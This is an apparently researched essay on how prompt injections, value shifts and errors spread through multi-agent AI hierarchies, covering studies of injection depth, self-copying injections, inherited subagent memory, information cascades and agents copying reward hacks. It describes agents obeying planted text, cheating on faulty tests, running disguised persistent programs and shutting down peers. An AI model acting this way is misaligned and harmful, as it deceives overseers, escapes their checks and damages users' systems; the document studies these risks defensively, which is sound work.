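An agent can obey a planted instruction only if it reads it. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, recorded reading and obeying separately. He gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, 20 office tasks and planted an instruction in the result of one of its first five tool calls. The attack succeeded in 60% of runs when the instruction was in the first result, 20% when it was in the second, 10% when it was in the third, and 0% when it was in the fourth or fifth.

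Most of the steep apparent decline with depth comes from runs that ended early. Every task needed at most three tool calls, and the agent often made fewer.

| Position of the planted text | Runs in which the agent reached it | Runs in which it obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| First tool call | 18 of 20 | 12 |
| Second | 7 of 20 | 4 |
| Third | 7 of 20 | 2 |
| Fourth | 4 of 20 | 0 |
| Fifth | 1 of 20 | 0 |

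In runs where the agent reached the injected text, it obeyed 67% of the time at the first position and 57% at the second. The rates at later positions were lower, but they come from a dozen runs in total. The attack never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 at any position, partly because that model often answered without calling a tool.

Rashidi calls the position "injection depth", but each run involved only one agent, so delegation depth was always zero. The main cause of the decline also has no counterpart in a hierarchy, because a root agent that waits for its subagents' reports will read them however many layers they have passed through.

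Rashidi also suggests that cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 67% of the successful attacks. This probably holds only for short tasks. For a research subagent that opens 40 pages, the first page is a small part of the risk.

### Planted text that looks like a finding

The protective argument also depends on planted text looking useless to the summariser. Early attacks fit that description, since most of them were commands to ignore the model's instructions. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, relying more on persuasion than on commands.

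Suppose a page about the winter range of electric buses states that its figures are valid only for buyers registered with a certain supplier. A conscientious summariser would include that condition because it appears to bear on the council's question. Xie's chain similarly passed on almost every false claim that the researchers presented as company policy or an urgent fix. An adversary can also choose wording that survives summarising.

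Summaries can contain instructions that were not in the source material. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a problem OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 with the summaries an agent writes when it runs out of context. In one training run of an unreleased model, OpenAI found 27 summaries that resembled jailbreaks (text meant to talk a model out of its rules), and at least one bogus instruction changed later behaviour. The programmer Simon Willison calls these "self-generated prompt injections".

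No outsider planted anything in that case, and the delegation depth was zero because the model wrote the summaries for its own later use. It also happened in training, not in a released product. Still, an agent that reads a summary often can't tell which parts came from the sources and which the summariser added, and the same is true of a root agent that reads a subagent's report.

### Measuring the gain for values

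An injected text can also influence later agents when its instructions are not passed on. If the text makes one agent favour secrecy over openness, that agent's report may favour secrecy too, and so may the next agent that reads it. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured how much of such a shift passes from one agent to another.

They took 56 values, such as equality, wealth and politeness, from a standard psychological survey and wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each. One question for equality is "Should everyone have the same opportunities in society?" Agents answered in at most 50 words, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it endorsed the value.

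To measure gain, the researchers showed an agent the answers of five others and asked it to examine them and give an updated answer. They told some of the five to endorse or reject the value strongly, and varied how strong this pressure was. They then fitted a straight line:

y = βx + c,

where x is the average score of the five answers, y is the score of the agent's own answer, and the slope β is the gain. With β = 0.6, raising the average from 4 to 6 raises the agent's score by 1.2. Since x is an average, moving only one of the five answers by two points would raise it by just 0.24.

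Average gains over the 56 values ranged from 0.32 to 0.61 across five models. The last column below is the gain multiplied by itself three times.

| Model | Average gain | Shift left after three layers at that gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 | 3% |

All five models therefore dampen a shift in an average value quite quickly. But the gain varies a lot between values, and after several layers most of the remaining shift is in the values with the highest gains. For Qwen3-8B, universal and caring values such as equality and helpfulness had an average gain of 0.45, compared with about 0.61 for the rest. Its gain for "preserving my public image" was 1.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.44, so the model might dampen or amplify a shift in that value.

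The same model's gain also depended on its instructions and on who seemed to be speaking. Telling it to give other agents' views high weight generally raised the gain, though by very different amounts for different values. Answers written from a range of national and professional viewpoints moved the model more than near-identical answers with about the same average score. A parent agent may therefore be easier to sway when subagents with different specialities all repeat a planted view, even if they took it from the same page.

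Part of the effect is deference to a confident tone. In a test on ten values, confident answers with no value content moved the agent's score over a range of 1.9 points, compared with 6.1 points for answers that argued for or against the value. Liu and colleagues conclude that about two thirds of the shift comes from the value content.

The rankings of individual values are less reliable than the averages. When the researchers measured the gains again with new questions, the correlation with the original gains was 0.60. None of the five models is recent, so the numbers are a better guide to how gain works than to its size in current systems.

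### From gain to decay

Liu and colleagues then tested whether a single agent's gain predicts what happens over several layers. They arranged Qwen3-8B agents in layers of five, with each agent reading all five answers from the layer before, and applied pressure only in the first layer. They tracked three values, with gains of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28.

The shift in the low-gain value faded almost at once, while the shift in the high-gain value decayed slowly, as expected if each layer multiplies the shift by the gain. After three layers, 2% of a shift is left at a gain of 0.28, 21% at 0.59, and 94% at 0.98. At 0.98, it would take 34 layers to halve the shift. Depth can therefore look like strong protection or none in the same model and arrangement, depending on the value an attacker targets.

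Compared with a real hierarchy, one feature of this test hinders an attacker and another helps. Every agent saw the original question and could return to its own opinion, which pulls shifted answers back much as a prior does in a Bayesian chain. A parent agent that reads a report on material it has never seen has less of an opinion to return to. However, the researchers put pressure on all five agents in the first layer, so no honest answers diluted the shift. A single poisoned leaf would start with a much smaller effect.

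### Which position matters most

In further tests, the researchers put pressure on one agent at a time and varied its position. They compared a chain, a tree, a star, a mesh and two layered networks. They measured the average shift in the final answers, divided by the intended shift in the agent under pressure.

The effect grew with the share of final answers that the agent could reach, and agents at the centre of a network had more effect than those at the edge. It shrank when the agent under pressure also read many unaffected answers. This suggests that, in a hierarchy, a compromised root or middle manager matters more than a compromised leaf, and that an agent that reads several honest reports passes on less of a dishonest one.

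The tree had the smallest average effect, at 0.11, and the mesh the largest, at 0.21. This isn't evidence that trees are safer, because the tree had four agents and the mesh had six, and the researchers warn against comparing networks of different sizes.

The average shift also understated the worst cases. In a subset of 60 combinations of value, network and position, the most affected final answer shifted on average 2.4 times as much as the mean, and in a quarter of the combinations it shifted by more than 30% of the intended amount. In a hierarchy that produces several pieces of work, one could be badly skewed even when the average shift is small.

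A simple formula predicted these results poorly. It multiplied the gain by the share of final answers within reach, then divided by one plus the number of agents that the agent under pressure reads. It explained 12% of the variation across 144 combinations, and in the star the correlation was slightly negative. One likely reason is that the formula uses the gain only once, no matter how many hops separate the agent from the final answer. Crude models like those for survival and gain above should probably be used to compare designs, not to forecast how a particular system will behave.

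### An instruction to the planner

Another result in the same paper seems to contradict the decay. Liu and colleagues built a pipeline of three Qwen3-8B agents, in which a planner outlined an opinion piece, a drafter wrote it and a reviser polished it. In half of the 36 runs, the researchers instructed the planner to hold a certain value strongly and let that value shape the argument. The drafter and reviser had ordinary instructions that didn't mention the value.

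Another model rated each stage from 1 to 7 for how strongly it endorsed the value.

| Value | Planner told to hold it? | Outline | Draft | Final piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment | No | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Detachment | Yes | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.89 |
| National security | No | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| National security | Yes | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

The instruction raised the outline's detachment score by four points, and 97% of that rise remained two hops later. For national security, the entire rise in score remained. One piece on meaningful careers praised freedom from "materialistic concerns", although nobody had instructed the reviser to favor detachment.

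This is partly because the researchers chose values with high gains. Detachment had a gain of 0.99 in the yes-or-no tests, so it should have lost almost nothing over two hops. National security had a gain of 0.81, so about a third of the rise should have disappeared and the final piece should have scored about 6, but it scored 7. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different scales and different kinds of text. The ratings had also reached the top of the scale, where a judge can't register any strengthening and may miss slight weakening.

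A better explanation is that the agents had different jobs. In the yes-or-no tests, each agent had to weigh other agents' answers before giving its own. The drafter had to turn an outline into an essay, and the reviser was told not to add new claims, so neither had any reason to ask whether detachment belonged in the piece. An agent will carry out what it receives if it treats it as a specification rather than as evidence it can discount.

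### Why the top differs from the bottom

Influence that enters at the top of a hierarchy travels down in briefs, which specify what each subagent should do. A brief is often a subagent's only account of what the user wants, so the subagent has nothing to compare it with. Because each subagent has only one parent, it also gets no uncorrupted brief to offset a corrupted one. Influence that enters at the bottom travels up in reports, which a parent can compare with other reports and with the original request.

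This may be why Xie's outdated notice reached the whole team from the hub but seldom spread from a worker.

The direction itself probably doesn't matter. If a subagent's report recommends a next step and the root agent copies that step into its next brief, the report becomes a specification too. This is quite likely when only one subagent worked on the question. Liu and colleagues didn't send the same content both up and down the same hierarchy, so their results can't separate the effect of direction from the effect of the agents' jobs.

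The planner in the pipeline also received its instruction directly from the researchers. An outsider who can only plant text on a web page must first get it past every agent between the page and the planner. The pipeline therefore shows what happens once an attacker controls the planner, but not how likely an attacker is to gain that control.

### What a subagent inherits

Besides its brief, a new subagent may receive its parent's conversation, memory files and permissions, depending on the software. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) distinguish between subagents that inherit all of the parent's memory, a selected part of it, or none.

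With full inheritance, the software copies the root agent's memory into every new subagent, so a text planted in that memory reaches subagents at every depth without having to survive a summary. With a fan-out of four and three layers below the root, that is 84 agents. If each agent instead writes a fresh brief for its subagents and the text survives each brief with probability 0.3, it reaches about four of the 84 on average.

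Cai and colleagues demonstrated this in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program. They gave the main agent a rule to open a certain file and report its contents whenever a user wrote "popcorn". Then they had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. When they wrote "popcorn" to the subagent, it opened the file, although nobody had given it the rule directly.

This confirms that the rule was active in the subagent, but the rule was harmless and came from the agent's own user. A subagent that inherits a hostile instruction from a web page might refuse it, so the 84 agents above are an upper limit on how many would obey such an instruction.

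Other software copies less to subagents. In Hermes and Agent Zero, two similar programs, subagents start from a prompt written for their role, so planted text reaches them only if the parent includes it. OpenClaw also uses such prompts for subagents with a single task, and makes full copies only for those that hold their own conversations. Narrow briefs partly block planted text, but they conflict with Lan and colleagues' advice to tell subagents what the parent has already established.

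Subagents also inherit memory as a snapshot, so if a root agent later finds a planted instruction and deletes it from its own memory, subagents that are already running keep their copies and may still act on them. Cai and colleagues derive this from how the software works, and they tested a related problem. A main agent checked that a shared file contained the word "SAFE" and recorded the result, while a subagent overwrote the file. The recorded result stayed in place, although it was now wrong.

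Permissions affect how much harm an injected goal does more than how far it spreads. By default, OpenClaw gave a subagent every tool except four for managing conversations, whatever its task. In one test, a subagent that had started with an unrelated prompt ran a disguised program and set it to start at every login. In another, a subagent that reported the price of Bitcoin shut down a second subagent when a user asked it to, although the two were equals under the same parent. A subagent following an injected goal could shut down an agent that checks the others in the same way.

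The researchers repeated their tests with models from five other companies and got the same results each time, which suggests that the fault lies more in the software than in any particular model. Their demonstrations show that these channels exist, but they did not report how often attacks through them succeed.

### Injections that copy themselves

Agents pass on an ordinary injected goal by accident, if at all. An attacker can also plant an instruction that tells the agent to copy that instruction into whatever it writes next. Every agent that obeys becomes a new source, so the instruction's survival rate is the probability that an agent obeys.

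*LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (Schneier) quotes the abstract of a 2024 paper that demonstrated a self-replicating prompt injection, named Morris II, against AI email assistants. More recently, OpenAI found such injections with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that looks for weaknesses in models during training. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes the company's September 2026 disclosure. In one example, a user asked an agent to answer an email, and hidden text in that email told the agent to append the full original message to its reply, so the reply carried the hidden text to the recipient. In another, an agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file.

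These examples matter for hierarchies because if a subagent writes the injected instruction into a shared file, an agent in any layer may later read it word for word, however carefully the layers in between summarise their reports.

OpenAI saw this only in simulated environments, with models based on GPT-5.4-mini and with GPT-5.5. Its published examples establish that a model will sometimes copy the injection, but each shows only one agent doing so, not a chain of agents infecting one another, and they include no success rates. In response, OpenAI made self-copying one of GPT-Red's goals so that future models will encounter such attacks in training. OpenAI credits GPT-Red with a sixfold reduction in GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on its hardest benchmark, but that benchmark covers direct injections, which don't spread this way.

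### Ideas that spread through persuasion

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested longer chains. It studied ideas that prompt an agent to pass them on once it has adopted them. Some were fairly harmless, such as a love of whales, and others were clearly harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate humans. An automated search produced texts that spread well.

In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project. The researchers gave one of them an idea to spread and allowed it only to send messages. They counted another agent as infected if it ended up clearly advocating the idea in its memory file. When the first agent could message all the others, the harmless ideas spread among most models. The belief in AI dominance spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

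Adoption fell sharply when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest. Most attempts failed at this second hop. The first agent had standing instructions to spread the idea, while the second had only been persuaded, so a survival rate measured at the first hop would greatly overestimate survival at the second. The search had also selected these texts for a network where one hop was enough.

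The second experiment was a chain of up to ten hops. At each hop, two agents briefly exchanged messages, and the software then erased their conversation. An idea could continue only if the new agent had saved it in its own files, along with something likely to make that agent pass it on. If this happens with probability p, the idea keeps spreading when each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, the same threshold as for corrupted briefs.

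Many ideas changed as they spread. In one chain, a message about the superiority of American technology turned into a remark that the agents depended on their Linux servers. In another, an argument for AI rights was reduced to the idea that a "chain of minds" should greet one another. The attacker's goal was often lost, but agents kept passing something on, and the share of new agents infected did not fall as the original idea faded.

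Neutral texts drift in similar ways. Here the drift is a partial defence, because it tends towards content that the agents find more acceptable, but it isn't reliable. When the researchers searched for texts that also preserved the idea, they found some that lasted over many hops, mostly by getting agents to copy passages exactly instead of paraphrasing them. Several others did well in the two-hop tests used for the search but lost the idea in longer chains.

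Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited. Harmful ideas spread less than harmless ones, and agents that already had a task or an identity were harder to infect than idle ones. Even in the runs with the belief in AI dominance, seriously harmful actions were rare. A brief warning about such ideas in an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune. The researchers expect these protections to come under more strain in larger and more capable systems, where effective variants have more opportunities to develop.

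Subagents usually have a task, which should make them harder to infect than the idle agents in the chain. They also receive their task from an agent they have reason to trust, a condition none of these tests reproduced.

### Up to the root and down again

A self-copying injection that starts at a leaf has to move up the hierarchy before it can spread widely, because each agent reports to only one parent. Suppose the hierarchy has three layers and a fan-out of four, and the injection survives each hop with probability s. It reaches the root with probability s³. If the root agent then starts a new set of subagents, the injection goes out in every brief.

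| Survival rate per hop | Chance of reaching the root | Agents affected by the new briefs if it does | Expected number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 14 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 63 | 46 |

Tripling the survival rate from 0.3 to 0.9 multiplies the expected number of affected agents by about 390, because the rate applies at each of the three steps up the hierarchy and at each of up to three steps back down. The table assumes the same rate in both directions. If agents follow briefs more readily than reports, as the writing pipeline suggests, an injected goal is less likely to survive each step up than the average rate implies, and more likely to survive each step down.

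For the best current models, the rate is probably far below any of these. If GPT-6 Sol obeyed self-copying injections as rarely as its score for indirect injections implies, s would be about 0.03, and each infected agent would have to pass the injection to about 35 new agents for it to keep spreading. But many hierarchies use cheaper models for their subagents, and a subagent that obeys an injection once can do damage even if the injection spreads no further.

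## Information cascades among agents

An agent can go wrong even if nobody has altered a message or planted an instruction in what it reads. If several agents before it reached the same conclusion, it may reasonably trust them over its own evidence. When each agent in turn does this, the result is an information cascade, in which a long run of agreement may rest on very little evidence. The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this in 1992, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently published another the same year in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

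### When following becomes rational

Suppose the council's root agent asks several subagents, one after another, whether electric buses would cope with the winter. Each subagent reads a different operator's records, and its evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others' evidence. It sees the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. Yes and no are equally likely at the outset, and each subagent gives the answer it judges more likely to be right. Say the right answer is yes.

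The first subagent has only its own evidence, so it says yes with probability 0.7. The second can infer that evidence from the first's answer. If its own evidence agrees, it repeats the answer. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and it tosses a coin.

Now suppose the first two subagents both said yes and the third's evidence points to no. That evidence cancels out the first subagent's, which leaves only the second's answer. Even allowing for the chance that the second tossed a coin, its probability of saying yes after a first yes is 0.85 if the buses cope and 0.65 if they don't. The third subagent therefore puts the chance of yes at 0.85/(0.85 + 0.65), or 57%, and says yes despite its own evidence. It would have said yes whatever its evidence was, so its answer gives the fourth no new information. The fourth and every later subagent are therefore in the same position as the third.

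If the first two disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third subagent starts afresh. Each pair of answers can thus end in three ways:

- both right, with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595;
- both wrong, with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195;
- one of each, with probability 0.21, after which the process starts again.

A cascade eventually forms, and it is wrong with probability

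0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595) ≈ 0.25.

A single subagent working alone is wrong 30% of the time, and even an endless sequence of subagents lowers the error rate only to 25%. If they could see one another's evidence, later subagents would become almost certain of the right answer.

### A planted first mover

Suppose an attacker controls the first subagent, which always says no, and the others take it for an ordinary colleague whose evidence is right 70% of the time. The second subagent says no with probability 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65, which starts a wrong cascade at once. Otherwise it says yes, the third subagent starts afresh, and a wrong cascade follows with the usual probability of 0.247. The total is

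0.65 + 0.35 × 0.247 ≈ 0.74.

One planted answer therefore triples the chance of a wrong cascade. The effect shrinks quickly if the planted agent answers later. Under the same rules, the chance is 0.47 if it goes second, 0.35 if third and 0.29 if fourth. These figures assume, as the 1992 paper does, that once a cascade has begun, later agents ignore anyone who deviates from it.

Reputation makes the problem worse. If the others believe that the first subagent's evidence is even slightly better than theirs, the second no longer faces a tie. It follows the first, everyone else does the same, and the group always adopts the planted answer. In their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) note that judges in the ancient Sanhedrin voted in reverse order of seniority, which limits the influence of senior judges on junior ones.

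### When learning stalls

*Steering the Herd* (2025) defines the condition for a cascade in terms of the public belief, which is the probability an outsider would assign to yes after seeing only the agents' answers. An agent whose evidence is right with probability q ignores that evidence when the public belief is above q or below 1 − q. In the bus example, q is 70% and two yeses raise the public belief to 75%, so the next agent ignores its own evidence.

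Stronger evidence could still overturn that belief, and Smith and Sørensen worked out in 2000 when such evidence is enough for a line of agents to eventually learn the truth. As the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues explains, this happens if and only if private evidence is unbounded, meaning that arbitrarily strong evidence for either answer can turn up, however rarely. If there is a limit to how strong the evidence can be, public belief can become so strong that no single agent's evidence would change its answer. An agent that can open the original test results may occasionally find nearly decisive evidence, which an agent working from a two-line summary probably can't.

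Unbounded evidence guarantees only that a wrong run eventually ends, which can take an extremely long time. It also helps only if agents keep gathering evidence. If private evidence takes even a little effort to obtain, agents eventually stop gathering it because they expect to follow their predecessors anyway. For AI agents, that effort would consume tokens and time.

Whether a cascade forms also depends on which answers agents can give. If each subagent reported an exact probability, its report would reveal its evidence and no cascade would form. Adding only a few options may not prevent one. Suppose agents can answer 0, ½ or 1 and their penalty is the squared distance from the truth. If their evidence is right 70% of the time, following it brings an average penalty of 0.3, while answering ½ brings a penalty of 0.25. The first agent therefore answers ½ whatever it has read, and so does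 every agent after it. In Banerjee's model, agents choose from a continuous range but are rewarded only for choosing exactly the right option. They may then copy an early choice exactly, because even a small adjustment would lose the reward if that choice was right.

### Why cascades break easily

A cascade of a thousand agents rests on no more evidence than a cascade of three, because agents from the third on add none. In the bus example, the public belief in the wrong answer, no, stays at 75% however many subagents repeat it. Suppose the root agent then shows everyone a new result pointing to yes, from a test that is right 70% of the time. The public belief in no falls to 57%, which still favors no but is low enough for private evidence to change an agent's answer. The next subagent whose own evidence points to yes puts the chance of no at only 36%, so it answers yes.

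Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much public signals help when each signal is right 75% of the time. Without public signals, the correct cascade is in progress by the thousandth individual with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal per thousand individuals raises this to 0.86, and ten raise it to 0.98.

This fragility also helps attackers, because a credible false signal can break a correct cascade just as easily. A weak signal released before anyone has decided can also do harm, because the first agents may follow it instead of revealing their own evidence.

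### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model on people. Participants each saw a private draw from one of two urns, announced in turn which urn they thought it came from, and received money if they were right. Cascades formed in most rounds in which the early announcements favored one urn. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the result and also found substantial cascades when they rewarded people for conforming.

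Simply counting earlier answers often leads people to the same choice as the reasoning the model assumes, so following the majority isn't evidence that they reason that way. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, repeated the experiment with 227 participants and concluded that fewer than 10% could make the deductions involved.

People also tend to follow others too little. According to *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), a 2010 meta-study by Weizsäcker found that participants relied on their own information more often than was good for them. This helps those who come later, because the participants' choices then reveal evidence that a cascade would have hidden. But people can follow others too much when several predecessors move at once. In a game where participants moved four at a time, they misread earlier choices so badly that they would have done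 better to ignore those choices. Subagents often work in parallel too, so an agent that reads a batch of their answers could make the same mistake.

### Cascades, chains and contagion

In a transmission chain, the message changes as it passes from agent to agent. In a cascade, the answer passes along unchanged, but the private evidence that each agent had and didn't use is lost. Contagion doesn't require private evidence, because an agent simply adopts a behaviour or claim it has seen.

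The difference between a cascade and contagion matters when someone tries to intervene. The tenth follower in a cascade adds no new evidence for following, so one good piece of public evidence can outweigh all ten. In contagion, each additional copy may increase the pressure to follow.

Researchers don't always distinguish information cascades from contagion. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses "information cascade" for posts that spread when agents see how many of their contacts have shared them. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post almost never shared it, while one that saw 20 of 100 do so shared it far more often. The proportion was the same, so the number of sharers also mattered. This is contagion in the sense used here, because the agents had no private evidence about a correct answer.

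### Which hierarchies allow a cascade

A cascade can form only when agents have their own evidence and can see earlier conclusions without the evidence behind them. Subagents that write to a shared memory file meet this condition, as do reviewers who see the previous reviewer's verdict. Subagents that a root agent starts one after another also meet it if each brief includes the answers so far. Lan and colleagues' advice to tell subagents what the main agent has already established can therefore create the conditions for a cascade.

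Isolated siblings that report to one parent don't meet the condition, because none of them sees another's answer before giving its own. The table compares nine such siblings, whose parent takes a majority vote, with a long line of agents that see earlier answers. Each piece of evidence is right 70% of the time, and the planted agent always gives the wrong answer. In the two lines, the planted agent answers first.

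| Arrangement | Chance of a wrong result, all honest | With one planted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated siblings, majority vote | 10% | 19% |
| Line of agents that weigh earlier answers as in the model | 25% | 74% |
| Line of agents that copy the first answer | 30% | 100% |

As with any majority vote, the low figures for siblings hold only if they don't all read the same poisoned page.

Adding layers doesn't by itself produce a cascade either, because a parent that only merges reports has no evidence of its own to ignore. But each layer of summarizing tends to keep conclusions and drop the evidence behind them, which makes agents that later read those conclusions more vulnerable to a cascade. A parent that could open the sources, but doesn't because all its reports agree, is in much the same position as the third subagent in the line.

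### Herding among language models

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts Music Lab, a well-known experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets. The researchers generated 48 new songs and gave each agent a persona with musical preferences. Each agent saw all the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw no information about earlier recommendations, some saw how many each song had received, and some saw both these counts and the titles ranked by them.

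The replication used 13 models and about 168,000 agents. In every model, visible counts shifted agents' recommendations away from their independent choices. The average divergence was about nine times that of the original human participants when only the counts were visible, and about four times when the songs were also ranked. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices in the ranked condition predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did.

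Human markets tended to correct themselves, with later choices matching independent appeal better than earlier ones in 15 of 16 markets. The models showed no consistent correction, and the average change was close to zero when songs were ranked. Reasoning models and those with higher scores on a general capability index followed the crowd less, but this did not reliably make them self-correct.

The comparison with people is rough because they listened to the music and could sample as many songs as they liked. There was also no right answer, so following the crowd was not necessarily a mistake. But the counts influenced which songs agents read at all, and that result does apply to research agents. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, the divergence shrank. A subagent that opens only the sources its predecessors recommended would likewise miss any evidence elsewhere that might change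 its conclusion.

*The PIMMUR Principles* casts doubt on some earlier reports of herding. In one such test, a single agent read how many other agents had chosen a given answer. Models often recognised this as a classic conformity experiment. When agents instead held a round-table discussion, herding fell considerably and in some cases vanished. Hashemi's counts came from real earlier choices, but the agents still saw only the totals, so part of this criticism may apply. The criticism matters less for hierarchies where subagents actually read a record of others' conclusions and never talk to one another.

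### Cheating that others have accepted

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents copy one another's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code written just to pass particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In most of the 17 experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

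Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

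Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels to separate the effect of seeing the example from the effect of seeing it approved. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat copied it.

These results only partly fit a cascade. Acceptance is a public signal, and agents treated it as evidence of what was allowed. But a rejected cheat should count against cheating, and many agents copied it anyway. Vaid's other explanation is that the record showed them a method that worked, which is closer to contagion. The agents also had better private information than agents in a cascade usually have, since their own instructions stated the rule.

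To check how fragile the behaviour was, the experiment included a chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule. After this warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% cheated when the record had already accepted it. In the basic cascade model, one credible signal should have had more effect than that, though a teammate's message may carry less authority than an official label.

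Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, or to only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels, because most neighbours chose for themselves whether to cheat. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated.

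### One agent that never gives way

Cascade theory assumes that each agent answers once. When agents discuss a question over several rounds, one that never changes its mind can gradually wear down the rest. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model from sociology:

b(t+1) = γs + (1 − γ)[αb(t) + (1 − α)m(t)].

Here b(t) is an agent's belief in round t, s is its initial belief, and m(t) is a weighted average of the beliefs of the agents it reads. γ measures how strongly the agent holds to its initial belief, and α measures how strongly it holds to its current one.

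If the other agents have no attachment to their initial beliefs (γ = 0), all of them eventually adopt the stubborn agent's view, even if they give it little weight. With some attachment, they settle on a mixture of that view and their initial beliefs. Suppose one of six agents is stubborn, and each honest agent's final belief is half its own initial belief and half the average view of the agents it reads. The stubborn agent then contributes 58% of the group's average belief if it is the hub that all the others report to, 31% if everyone reads everyone, and 23% if it is one of the agents reporting to an honest hub.

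The researchers tested this order with groups of six agents and six different models. They gave one agent a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and told it to defend that answer for ten rounds. They then measured how often an honest agent that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one, on questions that all the honest agents got right when there was no attacker. This happened 65% of the time with the attacker at the hub, 33% when everyone read everyone, and 24% with the attacker at the edge. This is the order the model predicts. The closeness of these percentages to the example's numbers means little, because the two sets measure different things and the example's half-and-half mixture was arbitrary.

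A subagent that believes a poisoned page and keeps defending it is at the edge, the weakest position, but an attacker there still persuaded other agents in roughly a quarter of cases. The danger here comes from repeated discussion, not from delegation depth. In idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), Abedini gives the example of an open network in which one company configures its agent to push the group towards a decision that benefits the company.

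As a defence, the researchers attached a trust score to each agent's messages, based on its answers to ten warm-up questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, this cut the attacker's success rate from 9% to 2%. When the attacker answered the warm-up questions correctly and lied afterwards, its success rate rose to 95%, because its messages carried a high trust score. Updating the scores on a random fifth of later questions reduced the rate to 15%.

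### Weighing or deferring

If agents weigh earlier answers as the cascade model assumes, an adversary planted as the first agent to answer succeeds about three quarters of the time, and good public evidence can undo the damage. If agents defer to earlier answers instead, the adversary always succeeds, and evidence may do little to help. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that language-model agents fall into a cascade in finite time, but the proof depends on modelling them as Bayesian learners.

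Models approximate Bayes' rule when they judge evidence on their own. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the correct probabilities, and small models' beliefs correlated less. Both deviated from the rule even when told to follow it. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) gave models a task much like the urn experiment, in which they saw a coloured ball and had to infer which of two boxes it came from. The models didn't always pick the likelier box, but they picked it more often when its probability was higher. Such randomness would keep a cascade from becoming complete, because an agent with contrary evidence would sometimes act on it and reveal it to the others.

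The group experiments point more towards deference. In the cascade model, an agent that repeats itself adds no evidence, but in the Friedkin–Johnsen model its influence accumulates every round. The Friedkin–Johnsen model matched the agents' beliefs closely and, when fitted to the first seven rounds of discussion, also predicted the last three well for most of the language models. However, the attacker argued for its answer in each round, so the other agents may have responded to new arguments as well as to repetition.

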